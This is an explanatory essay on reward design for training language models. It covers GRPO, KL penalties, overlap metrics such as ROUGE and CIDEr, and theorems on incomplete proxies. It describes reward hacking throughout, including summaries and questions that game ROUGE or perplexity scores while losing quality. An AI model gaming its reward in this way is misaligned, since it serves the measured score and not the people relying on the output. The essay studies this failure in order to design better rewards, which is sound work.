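# Hand-designed and learned rewards for behaviour that must be good in several ways at once

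## Rewards, metrics and what it means to optimise only part of quality

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its outputs. A reward function assigns each output a number, called the reward, and training changes the system so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Developers use this method on language models that can already write, to make their writing more helpful, more correct or more to people's taste. Some reward functions are formulas that people write, and others are themselves trained models.

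Most writing has to be good in several ways at once, but the reward is a single number. A summary of a news article, for example, should be complete (it gives the main facts), accurate (it asserts nothing that the article does not support), readable and short. Training will raise the reward, but whether it improves all four qualities depends on how people designed the reward, and it may well improve two of them and ruin a third. Partial optimisation is training that improves the measured qualities while others stagnate or get worse.

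### One round of training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt and the text so far, and draws the next token accordingly. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model can therefore be treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and this rule is called the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main training algorithms and starts from their shared goal, which is to raise the average reward of the policy's outputs, weighted by probability. The articles and the reward function usually stay fixed during a run, so training can raise this average only by moving probability from some summaries to others.

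In each training step, the policy receives an article and writes several summaries of it, and the reward function scores each summary. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the tokens of high-scoring summaries become more likely in that context and the tokens of low-scoring ones less likely. The next step starts from the adjusted policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a run of 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, for a total of over five million scored outputs.

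The model usually gets a score only after the text is finished, and the simplest schemes apply that score equally to every token. A summary with an excellent first sentence and a false second one gets a single score for both. Training also reinforces features that happen to accompany high scores. If the higher-scoring summaries happen to be longer, training makes longer summaries more likely, whether or not anyone intended that.

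### Relative scores and the KL penalty

To know whether a reward of 0.6 is good news, the algorithm needs something to compare it with. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which compares each output with other outputs for the same prompt:

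$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes output $i$ more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative). If four summaries of one article earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt because only the comparison within the group counts. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64.

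Under this formula, if all the summaries in a group are equally readable, readability contributes nothing to that update, however much weight it carries in the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 yield exactly the same advantages as the widely spread scores above, so a difference that is only measurement noise can change the policy as much as a real one.

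Left to itself the policy may wander a long way from the model it started as. Most recipes therefore include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $x$ is the article, $y$ the summary, $R$ the reward function, $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model (normally the model that training started from), and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. A summary that has become ten times as likely counts as 2.3 in the average (the natural logarithm of ten), and one whose probability has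 not changed counts as zero.

The penalty is used because a reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. Over-optimisation is training against a proxy past the point where real quality starts to fall, and *DeepSeekMath* presents the penalty as the standard defence against it. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the penalty, the policy easily reached high reward, but its text had higher perplexity, meaning that a separate language model assigned it a lower probability, which is a rough sign of unnatural writing.

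The penalty thus protects qualities that nobody has listed, provided the starting model had them. It cannot supply a quality that the starting model lacked, and it penalises good departures from that model as much as bad ones. Perhaps for that reason, practice varies. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ at 0.04. The DeepSeek-R1 run used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the policy move very far from the starting model. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which both concern mathematical reasoning with software tools, drop the penalty; *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration. Dropping it is easier to defend when a program can check the final answer than for tasks such as summarisation, where no such check exists.

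### Counting shared words

Many rewards for text began as metrics for evaluating it. People write one or more reference texts, and a formula measures how much the machine's text, called the candidate, has in common with them. The formula usually counts shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words.

BLEU, from machine translation, measures the share of a candidate's n-grams (normally of one to four words) that also occur in a reference. It gives no credit for surplus repetitions and penalises texts that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004), designed for summaries, counts how many of the reference's n-grams, word sequences or word pairs the candidate recovers. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), proposed for translation, matches single words, accepts words with the same stem or a related meaning, and favours matches in unbroken runs. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a metric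 for image captions, counts the n-grams a candidate shares with a set of references and gives rare n-grams more weight.

Such counting can score a false summary above a true one. In a made-up example, the reference summary is "The council voted to close the Elm Street library in March." The candidate "The council voted not to close the Elm Street library in March" is false, but it contains all eleven words of the reference, so its ROUGE score on single words is 100%. On two-word runs it scores nine out of ten. A true candidate, "Councillors chose to shut the Elm Street branch in March," scores only six out of eleven on single words and three out of ten on two-word runs.

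Real candidates are rarely so contrived, and the metrics do well on coarse distinctions. Vedantam and colleagues showed people pairs of captions for a photograph, asked which was more similar to other people's captions of it, and checked how often each metric picked the same one. When one caption in the pair belonged to a different photograph, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr matched the human choice at least 98% of the time. When people had written both captions for the right photograph, agreement fell to between 65% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most comparisons in GRPO are of this harder kind, since all the summaries in a group are about the same article.

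The CIDEr paper states that the caption most like what people typically write is often not the one people like best. Even a perfect overlap metric would measure only similarity to the references.

### Omission, bad measurement, bad combination

A reward for summaries can fail because it omits a quality, measures one badly, or combines good measurements badly. Distinguishing these failures is useful because fixing one does not fix the others.

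The simplest way for a reward to cover only part of quality is to omit a property. Suppose a reward for summaries measures completeness, accuracy and readability well but ignores length. Longer summaries have room for more facts, so completeness rises and no other part of the score falls. After enough rounds of training, the summaries approach the length of the article. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, omitted readability. It covered the correctness of the final answer and the format of the output. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. In advertising, *RELATE* (2026) describes a model whose reward covered only the structure of the text. That model had the best structure of the versions compared, but low diversity and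 semantic quality.

Bad measurement occurs when a quality is on the list but its score does not track it. In the library example, using word overlap to measure accuracy will reward the summary with the stray "not". Such errors are worse in training than in evaluation, because the policy produces very many texts and any text that gets an undeserved high score becomes more likely. Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose, or that harm that purpose.

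Vedantam and colleagues looked for ways that bad captions could score well on their own metric, CIDEr. They found that the score sometimes rose when a long sentence repeated words that were likely to match, so they added a penalty for differing in length from the reference. A bad caption could still avoid this penalty by repeating those words until it reached the right length, so they also capped the credit for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference. Finally, they stopped counting different forms of a word as equal, because this had let wrong endings pass. The revised metric, CIDEr-D, still ranked sentences much as the original did (rank correlation 0.94).

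Bad combination can happen when every single score is right. Scalarisation is the step that turns several scores into one number, most often by a weighted sum. Imagine faithful scores between 0 and 1 for each of the four qualities, with equal weights:

| | Complete | Accurate | Readable | Short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| Summary B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.800 |

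Summary B wins, although half of what it asserts is false. No editor would make that trade, but the equal weights make it automatically.

Putting more weight on a quality is also not enough to ensure that it improves. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models that turn a written description of a process into a formal diagram. With 60% of the reward's weight on correct syntax, a Llama model ended with a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another reward the paper tested. For a Qwen model, the extra weight changed the syntax score by only 0.001. The two rewards may differ in more than their weights, so the weighting may not have caused Llama's lower score, but the results show that one cannot predict the syntax score from the weights alone.

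The usual way to detect these faults is to track a held-out quality, one measured for evaluation but left out of the training reward. The benchmark of Ramamurthy and colleagues evaluates each task on several metrics to make reward hacking on any one of them visible. For news summaries, these include ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, a measure of factual consistency, and BertScore, which compares texts by a language model's internal representations of their words. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, explain the need for a separate measure with Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". After training with ROUGE as the reward, a high ROUGE score is weak evidence of a good summary.

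### Formulas, trained models and rubrics

A hand-designed reward uses a formula that people write, such as word overlap with a reference, a deduction for each word over sixty, or a test of whether a program runs. Recent papers often use the term "rule-based rewards", which the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) defines as rewards that come from checking outputs against specific rules. A learned reward is computed by a model trained on examples or human judgements. The most common kind is the reward model, which learns from comparisons between outputs to predict which one people would prefer. Franceschelli and Musolesi see learned rewards as useful for qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, which have no agreed metric. People can often tell which of two summaries is better even when they can't write a formula for "better". But their judgements are expensive to collect, and people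 disagree and have biases.

Rubrics fall between formulas and learned rewards. A rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a language model uses to grade an output. This model is called the judge, or in some papers the verifier. For the library story, the criteria might be that the summary states the decision and the date, that the article supports every claim in it, that a newcomer could follow it, and that it stays under sixty words. People choose the criteria and weights, as with a formula, so a rubric can omit a quality. A trained model decides whether the output meets each criterion, as with a learned reward, so it can also misjudge a quality that the rubric includes.

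The first advantage of hand-designed rewards is their low cost. Counting words costs almost nothing, while human studies are slow and expensive. Vedantam and colleagues wanted an automatic metric for that reason, and nobody could read the five million outputs of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run.

Hand-designed formulas are also open to inspection and easy to amend. CIDEr's designers found its loopholes because they could read the formula and ask what would exploit it. To stop the mixing of languages, DeepSeek's researchers added to the reward the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, a change anyone can see exactly. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

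A formula gives the same score for the same text and references in any laboratory. A model asked to judge is less consistent. To build the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model, the DeepSeek-R1 team had a judge compare each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the verdicts because an answer's position could influence the result. A reward model with frozen parameters does give repeatable scores, but only people who have a copy of it can reproduce them.

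The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also makes a stronger claim, that validation by rules is "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and *DeepSeek-R1* cites reward hacking of neural reward models in large-scale training as a reason for using only rules on reasoning tasks. The claim is plausible for a mathematics problem, where the rule compares a final answer with the known one, which is very nearly the test people want. It does not hold for every hand-written formula, as the repairs to CIDEr show. Of the four qualities of a news summary, only shortness has an exact formula, while completeness, accuracy and readability need proxies.

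## Listing the qualities that matter, and what an omitted one costs

Before a reward can be written or trained, someone has to decide which qualities it should cover. For a news summary, completeness, accuracy, readability and brevity are a reasonable start, but an editor would soon add that the summary should put the main fact first, avoid repeating itself and treat the people in the story fairly.

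### Why the list stays incomplete

Researchers who evaluate generated text have not settled on a list of qualities either. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count covering 165 papers, which together rated text on 204 named dimensions of quality. These reduced to 71 distinct criteria. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the criteria from 3,334 papers and sort them into a published taxonomy of 111. They had to add six criteria that the taxonomy lacked.

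No one needs all 117 for one task, but a short list can leave out something vital. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, took popular criteria for six kinds of text from an earlier survey. The criteria for summaries are informativeness, non-redundancy, clear references, focus, structure and fluency. None of these covers whether the article supports the summary's claims, so a reward built strictly from this list would omit accuracy.

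Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract because neither covers everything. Designers fail to think of some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the work of specifying. They can name some qualities but cannot yet turn them into a reward that training can use. They may also leave gaps on purpose, to fill when they know more. Human contracts still work because law and custom fill such gaps. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

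Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Who Validates the Validators?* that nobody can fix the criteria completely before judging outputs. They watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's outputs and asks the user to mark sample outputs good or bad. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria went on refining them, and some participants went back to change earlier grades.

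Nine people is a small group, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern among domain experts and lay users. It also questions whether people are discovering what they really want or just reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. If they are just reacting, their list of qualities may miss faults that appear only after training has changed the policy.

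### Paying for the part one can measure

Economists studied incomplete incentives long before anyone trained language models. The standard treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not cover.

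In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. Effort has a personal cost, and the employer sees only noisy measurements of some of the results. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to each measurement. With one measured task (basic skills, task 1) and one that nobody can measure (higher-order thinking, task 2), and a teacher who puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate is

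$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\,\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher puts more effort into that task, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measurement is noisy (large $\sigma_1^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (large $r$).

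The best reward for a measurable quality depends on how work on it affects the other qualities. Suppose the tests measure basic skills perfectly, so the denominator is 1, and both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, with $B_1=B_2=1$. If the tasks do not affect each other, $C_{12}$ is zero and the best bonus rate is 1, the full value of the work. If $C_{12}$ is half of $C_{22}$, the best rate falls to 0.5. If the tasks compete completely for the same hours, $C_{12}$ equals $C_{22}$ and the best rate is zero. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best rate rises above 1.

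Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for home repairs. A customer can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and that the builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and does not mind how those hours are divided. A bonus for punctuality would then draw all the hours to finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus.

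This depends on the builder doing some decent work for the fixed fee. In a language model, the closest counterpart to that work is the quality the model already has before reward training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward and cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward, so it may be better to reward speed less strongly or not at all. Similarly, a designer who can score completeness but not readability might train only lightly on completeness, to keep the readability the model started with.

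A language model does not get tired, so the argument carries over only if something else is scarce. In a sixty-word summary, space is scarce, because words used to add a fact can't be used to explain one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume scarcity explicitly. Their agent divides a fixed budget among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if a quality that the evaluation covers had weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$, and a quality that it misses had weight $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Here $w_i$ is the quality's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, and $\lambda$ is the extent to which the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. They prove that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more than its ideal share of the budget, and usually gets less.

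A small example illustrates the size of the loss. Two qualities matter equally, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. An even split is ideal. If the reward covers only the first quality, with $r_1=w_1=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the split becomes 80 to 20 and the sum of the two qualities drops by about 5%. With $\lambda=0.9$, the split is about 99 to 1 and the sum drops by about 23%.

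A single overall score need not be distorted, though Wang and Huang treat any such score as covering just one dimension of quality, however the evaluator arrived at it. If the score gave every quality its true weight, $r_i$ would equal $w_i$ throughout and their own formula would show no distortion. Distortion arises when a quality fails to affect the score or affects it by the wrong amount.

### A proxy that covers J of L attributes

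Wang and Huang compare the outcome with an ideal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead give conditions under which optimising an incomplete reward must leave people worse off than if they had done nothing.

In the model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility rises whenever any one of them rises. Raising any attribute uses more of a limited shared resource, so not every combination of attribute values is feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine starts from some initial state and gradually changes it to raise a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. Eventually the proxy gets as high as these constraints allow.

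Theorem 1 says that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the process has settled and some omitted attribute $k$ is still above its floor.
2. Lower $k$ slightly. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on $k$, but some of the resource is now free.
3. Spend the freed resource on an attribute $j$ that the proxy does include. The new state is feasible and its proxy value is higher.
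4. So the earlier state did not have the highest possible proxy value, and the process cannot have settled there.

The argument holds even if the machine is not hostile to $k$ and does not represent it. Any amount of $k$ above the floor is a resource the machine could use to increase the proxy. The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, since people may be happy with it if they care little about $k$ or if the floor is high enough.

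Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the trade must end badly. For every utility level $u$, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When the condition holds, then for any $u$, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, there is a threshold such that full optimisation drives utility down to $u$ or lower if the attribute's floor is below that threshold. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

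The argument starts from a state with the highest proxy value among those worth at least $u$, which exists by compactness. From there the machine can still raise the proxy value by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a proxy attribute. Since no state worth at least $u$ has a higher proxy value, that step must lead to a state worth less than $u$.

The last step leads to arbitrarily bad outcomes only if the omitted attribute can itself get arbitrarily bad, which is why the theorem has a condition on lower limits. A readability score between 0 and 1 can only fall to 0, so the theorem does not imply unlimited damage to a summary, though the loss may be enough to make it useless.

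### A worked case with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy covers only A and B.

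Suppose that no value can go below zero and that the system starts with A and B at 2 and C and D at 6.78. Let training raise A and B together, with C and D giving way equally:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 4.00 | 5.83 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
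| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Utility peaks at 20. Beyond 6.78, people would have been better off with the original system. Anyone who compared the proxy with utility early in the run would have found excellent agreement.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn with sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resource used on it. In this example it is $1/(2s)$ for an attribute with value $s$. At the start, giving up a little diversity yields about 3.4 times as much revenue. When all four values are 5, the exchange is one for one. When revenue (A) is 6 and diversity (C) is 3.74, giving up a unit of diversity adds only 0.62 units of revenue, but the exchange continues because the proxy includes revenue and not diversity.

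### Which proxies are safe to raise?

The table describes one path. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any path could go wrong. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average true reward and average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

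A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Some omissions pass this test. Imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot simply picks a set of rooms. The proxy misses some differences, but it never reverses one. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters less, taken together, than any single thing the proxy includes. (In this example the kitchen matters exactly as much as each of the others, which produces ties and no reversals.)

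The same proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. It gives 0.5 to a policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation, so if two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, a small change in those frequencies can raise one average and lower the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because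 it covers any set that contains all small variations of some policy.

Language models are stochastic policies, so a summary reward that omits accuracy is hackable in this sense if accuracy matters at all. Skalse and colleagues expect learned rewards to be "almost certainly hackable" too. If the set of policies is finite, as when a developer picks one of a handful of finished models, every true reward has some informative proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this finite-set theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. It also derives the main impossibility result as a special case of a more general one.

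Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never come across those policies. They note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

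*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would notice. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the base is the initial state of the recommendation system, hacking occurs only if utility falls below 17.6, so the slide from 20 to 19.5 does not count.

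### When an omission does less harm

The theorems about shared resources describe a system at its limits. If a policy starts well short of them, writing clumsy sentences that convey few facts, training can improve several qualities at once. Work on the measured qualities may also improve omitted ones. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning can improve both accuracy and coherence, so rewarding only one can raise the other. This reduces the loss in their model but does not remove it unless every omitted quality moves perfectly with some measured one.

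Existing ratings suggest that such help is uneven. Sai and colleagues compared human scores on different criteria across six text-generation tasks and found that most correlations were low (under 0.3) or moderate (0.3 to 0.5). The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. An earlier study of translation found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy, so a single score loses less information there. For text generated from structured data, fluency was only weakly related to whether the text covered the data.

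Even a high correlation between qualities in such data is weak protection when the reward omits one of them. The correlation may arise because good systems are better than bad ones at everything, which does not show that pushing one system towards fluency will make it more adequate. The effect of the omission depends on how the qualities vary together among the outputs of the policy in training, and the discussion of combined scores gives an exact formula for this relation. The correlation can also change during the run, as in the table above, where proxy and utility rise together until the halfway point and then diverge.

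Stopping early is another protection. In the four-attribute case, a developer who stopped at A = B = 5 would get the best possible result from a badly incomplete proxy. But the developer can't tell from the proxy when to stop, so someone has to track diversity and well-being as held-out qualities, at least occasionally.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse limits on what the machine may change. If it must hold every omitted attribute at its initial value, and the proxy is the true utility function with those values filled in, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But there may be no gain to make. In the worked case, holding C and D at 6.78 leaves no room to increase the sum of A and B, so utility stays at 17.6, although 20 was possible. The method also requires the machine to preserve qualities that nobody has listed. The KL penalty is a crude substitute, since it penalises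 harmless changes too.

Updating the proxy is more promising, but only if the machine is well behaved. In the worst case, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which never wastes resources and reduces omitted attributes only to benefit those in the proxy. The designer picks the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those where an extra unit of resource currently adds the most utility. Near the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases utility. If the machine moves slowly enough for the designer to choose again before it leaves that neighbourhood, utility keeps rising until the $J+1$ highest sensitivities are equal.

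In the worked case, the designer would begin with A and B and stop when all four values reached 5. The equal starting values make this unusually easy. In general, the procedure guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. Combining it with the limit on impact guarantees the best outcome. With this combination, the proxy at each step contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds all others fixed. Trading C for A until both are 5 raises utility from 17.6 to 18.8, and trading D for B then raises it to 20.

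Both procedures allow the current proxy to leave out some attributes, but they assume that the designer can list all $L$ attributes and compare their sensitivities. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed offers some hope, because people notice missing attributes by reading fresh outputs, and developers can revise a rubric during training. This works only for faults that a reader can see. Someone who reads only a summary will not notice that it dropped a qualification from the article.

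## Writing a formula for each quality and testing it before training

Designers need a formula to score each quality on their list. A formula that looks sensible on existing texts may fail once training starts to raise the score, because the policy then produces texts that nobody had in mind when choosing the formula. Researchers have seen this with summaries, questions, mathematical reasoning and synthetic speech. Designers can catch some of these failures before training by computing the reward for a few well-chosen outputs and checking whether it ranks them as people do.

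### Training summaries on ROUGE

An early example is *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One was supervised learning, which raised the probability of each next word in a human-written summary. Another was reinforcement learning, which started from the supervised model and used ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's summary and the human-written one share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For each article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score of the two, and less likely if it had the lower.

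The third kind of training mixed the other two:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}}$$

Training lowers the loss $L_{\text{mixed}}$. The first term falls when high-scoring summaries become more likely, and the second falls when the human-written summary becomes more likely. The weight $\gamma$ was 0.9984, partly to compensate for the different sizes of the two terms, so a value this close to 1 does not necessarily mean that training was almost pure reinforcement learning.

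Five people then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written each one. ROUGE-1 in the table counts single words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Readability collapsed because ROUGE-L does not require complete sentences. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences near the end. One summary of a report on a Formula One race ended with "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", followed by stray words and full stops. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article and 44.00 for the mixed model's. The fragments probably helped the score because common words such as "in" and "the"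 are likely to match something in the reference.

The fall in relevance is more surprising, since ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary captures the important content. Raters may have found it hard to give credit for content in broken sentences, but either way, word overlap predicted their opinion poorly. When Paulus and colleagues instead used ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

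Mixed training lowered ROUGE-L by about two points but got the best human ratings for both qualities. The supervised term works much like a KL penalty, but it pulls the policy towards human-written summaries instead of the starting model.

### Two proxies for a good question

One remedy is to give each quality its own score. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, tried this with a model that reads a passage and writes a question to which a given phrase in the passage is the answer. They rewarded fluency, measured as low perplexity under a separate language model. They also rewarded relevance, measured as the overlap between the intended answer and a question-answering system's answer to the generated question. Both rewards are hand-designed formulas that use a trained model's output.

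One passage traced Methodist beliefs to "john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", and the two names were the intended answer. With only the fluency reward, the model wrote "according to the writings of the church's founders" over and over. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. With only the answering reward, the model wrote "who in anglicans?", which is hardly a question, but its last word is right next to the answer in the passage. Across the test set, using only the answering reward raised the answering score by 3.9 points but worsened perplexity by 226.

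Using both rewards together corrected that imbalance and improved both proxies. The answering score rose by 2.0 points and perplexity fell by 16.3. But human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.34 to 3.05 for fluency and from 3.12 to 2.75 for relevance. Human-written questions scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance. Hosking and Riedel also tried a third reward, from a model trained to tell human-written questions from generated ones. With all three rewards, fluency was 2.89 and relevance was 2.82.

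Hosking and Riedel had kept a supervised objective throughout this training, so mixing in a supervised objective, which worked for Paulus and colleagues, is not a reliable safeguard. The problem was the scores used as rewards. Across all the rated questions, the answering score had a correlation of 0.44 with human ratings of relevance, and the perplexity score had one of 0.36 with ratings of fluency. Both scores distinguished the very worst questions from the rest, but not the mediocre from the good. Hosking and Riedel suggest that such scores might still be useful for filtering finished questions.

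Scialom and Staiano (2019), in *Ask to Learn*, tried to prevent this kind of gaming with a reward that had two opposing terms. They wanted "curious" questions, which follow naturally from a sentence but are not answered by it. Their reward was a question-answering model's confidence that the surrounding paragraph contains the answer, minus its confidence that the sentence does. A question whose answer is in the sentence gains nothing, because it raises both terms.

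Human raters scored 50 test cases on a five-point scale. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65, grammatical correctness stayed at 4.07, and soundness (whether the question makes sense) fell from 3.21 to 3.09. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, though a second model, with extra training beforehand, showed the same pattern. The reward had no term for soundness, so a drop in it is unsurprising.

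### Three rewards that rose together

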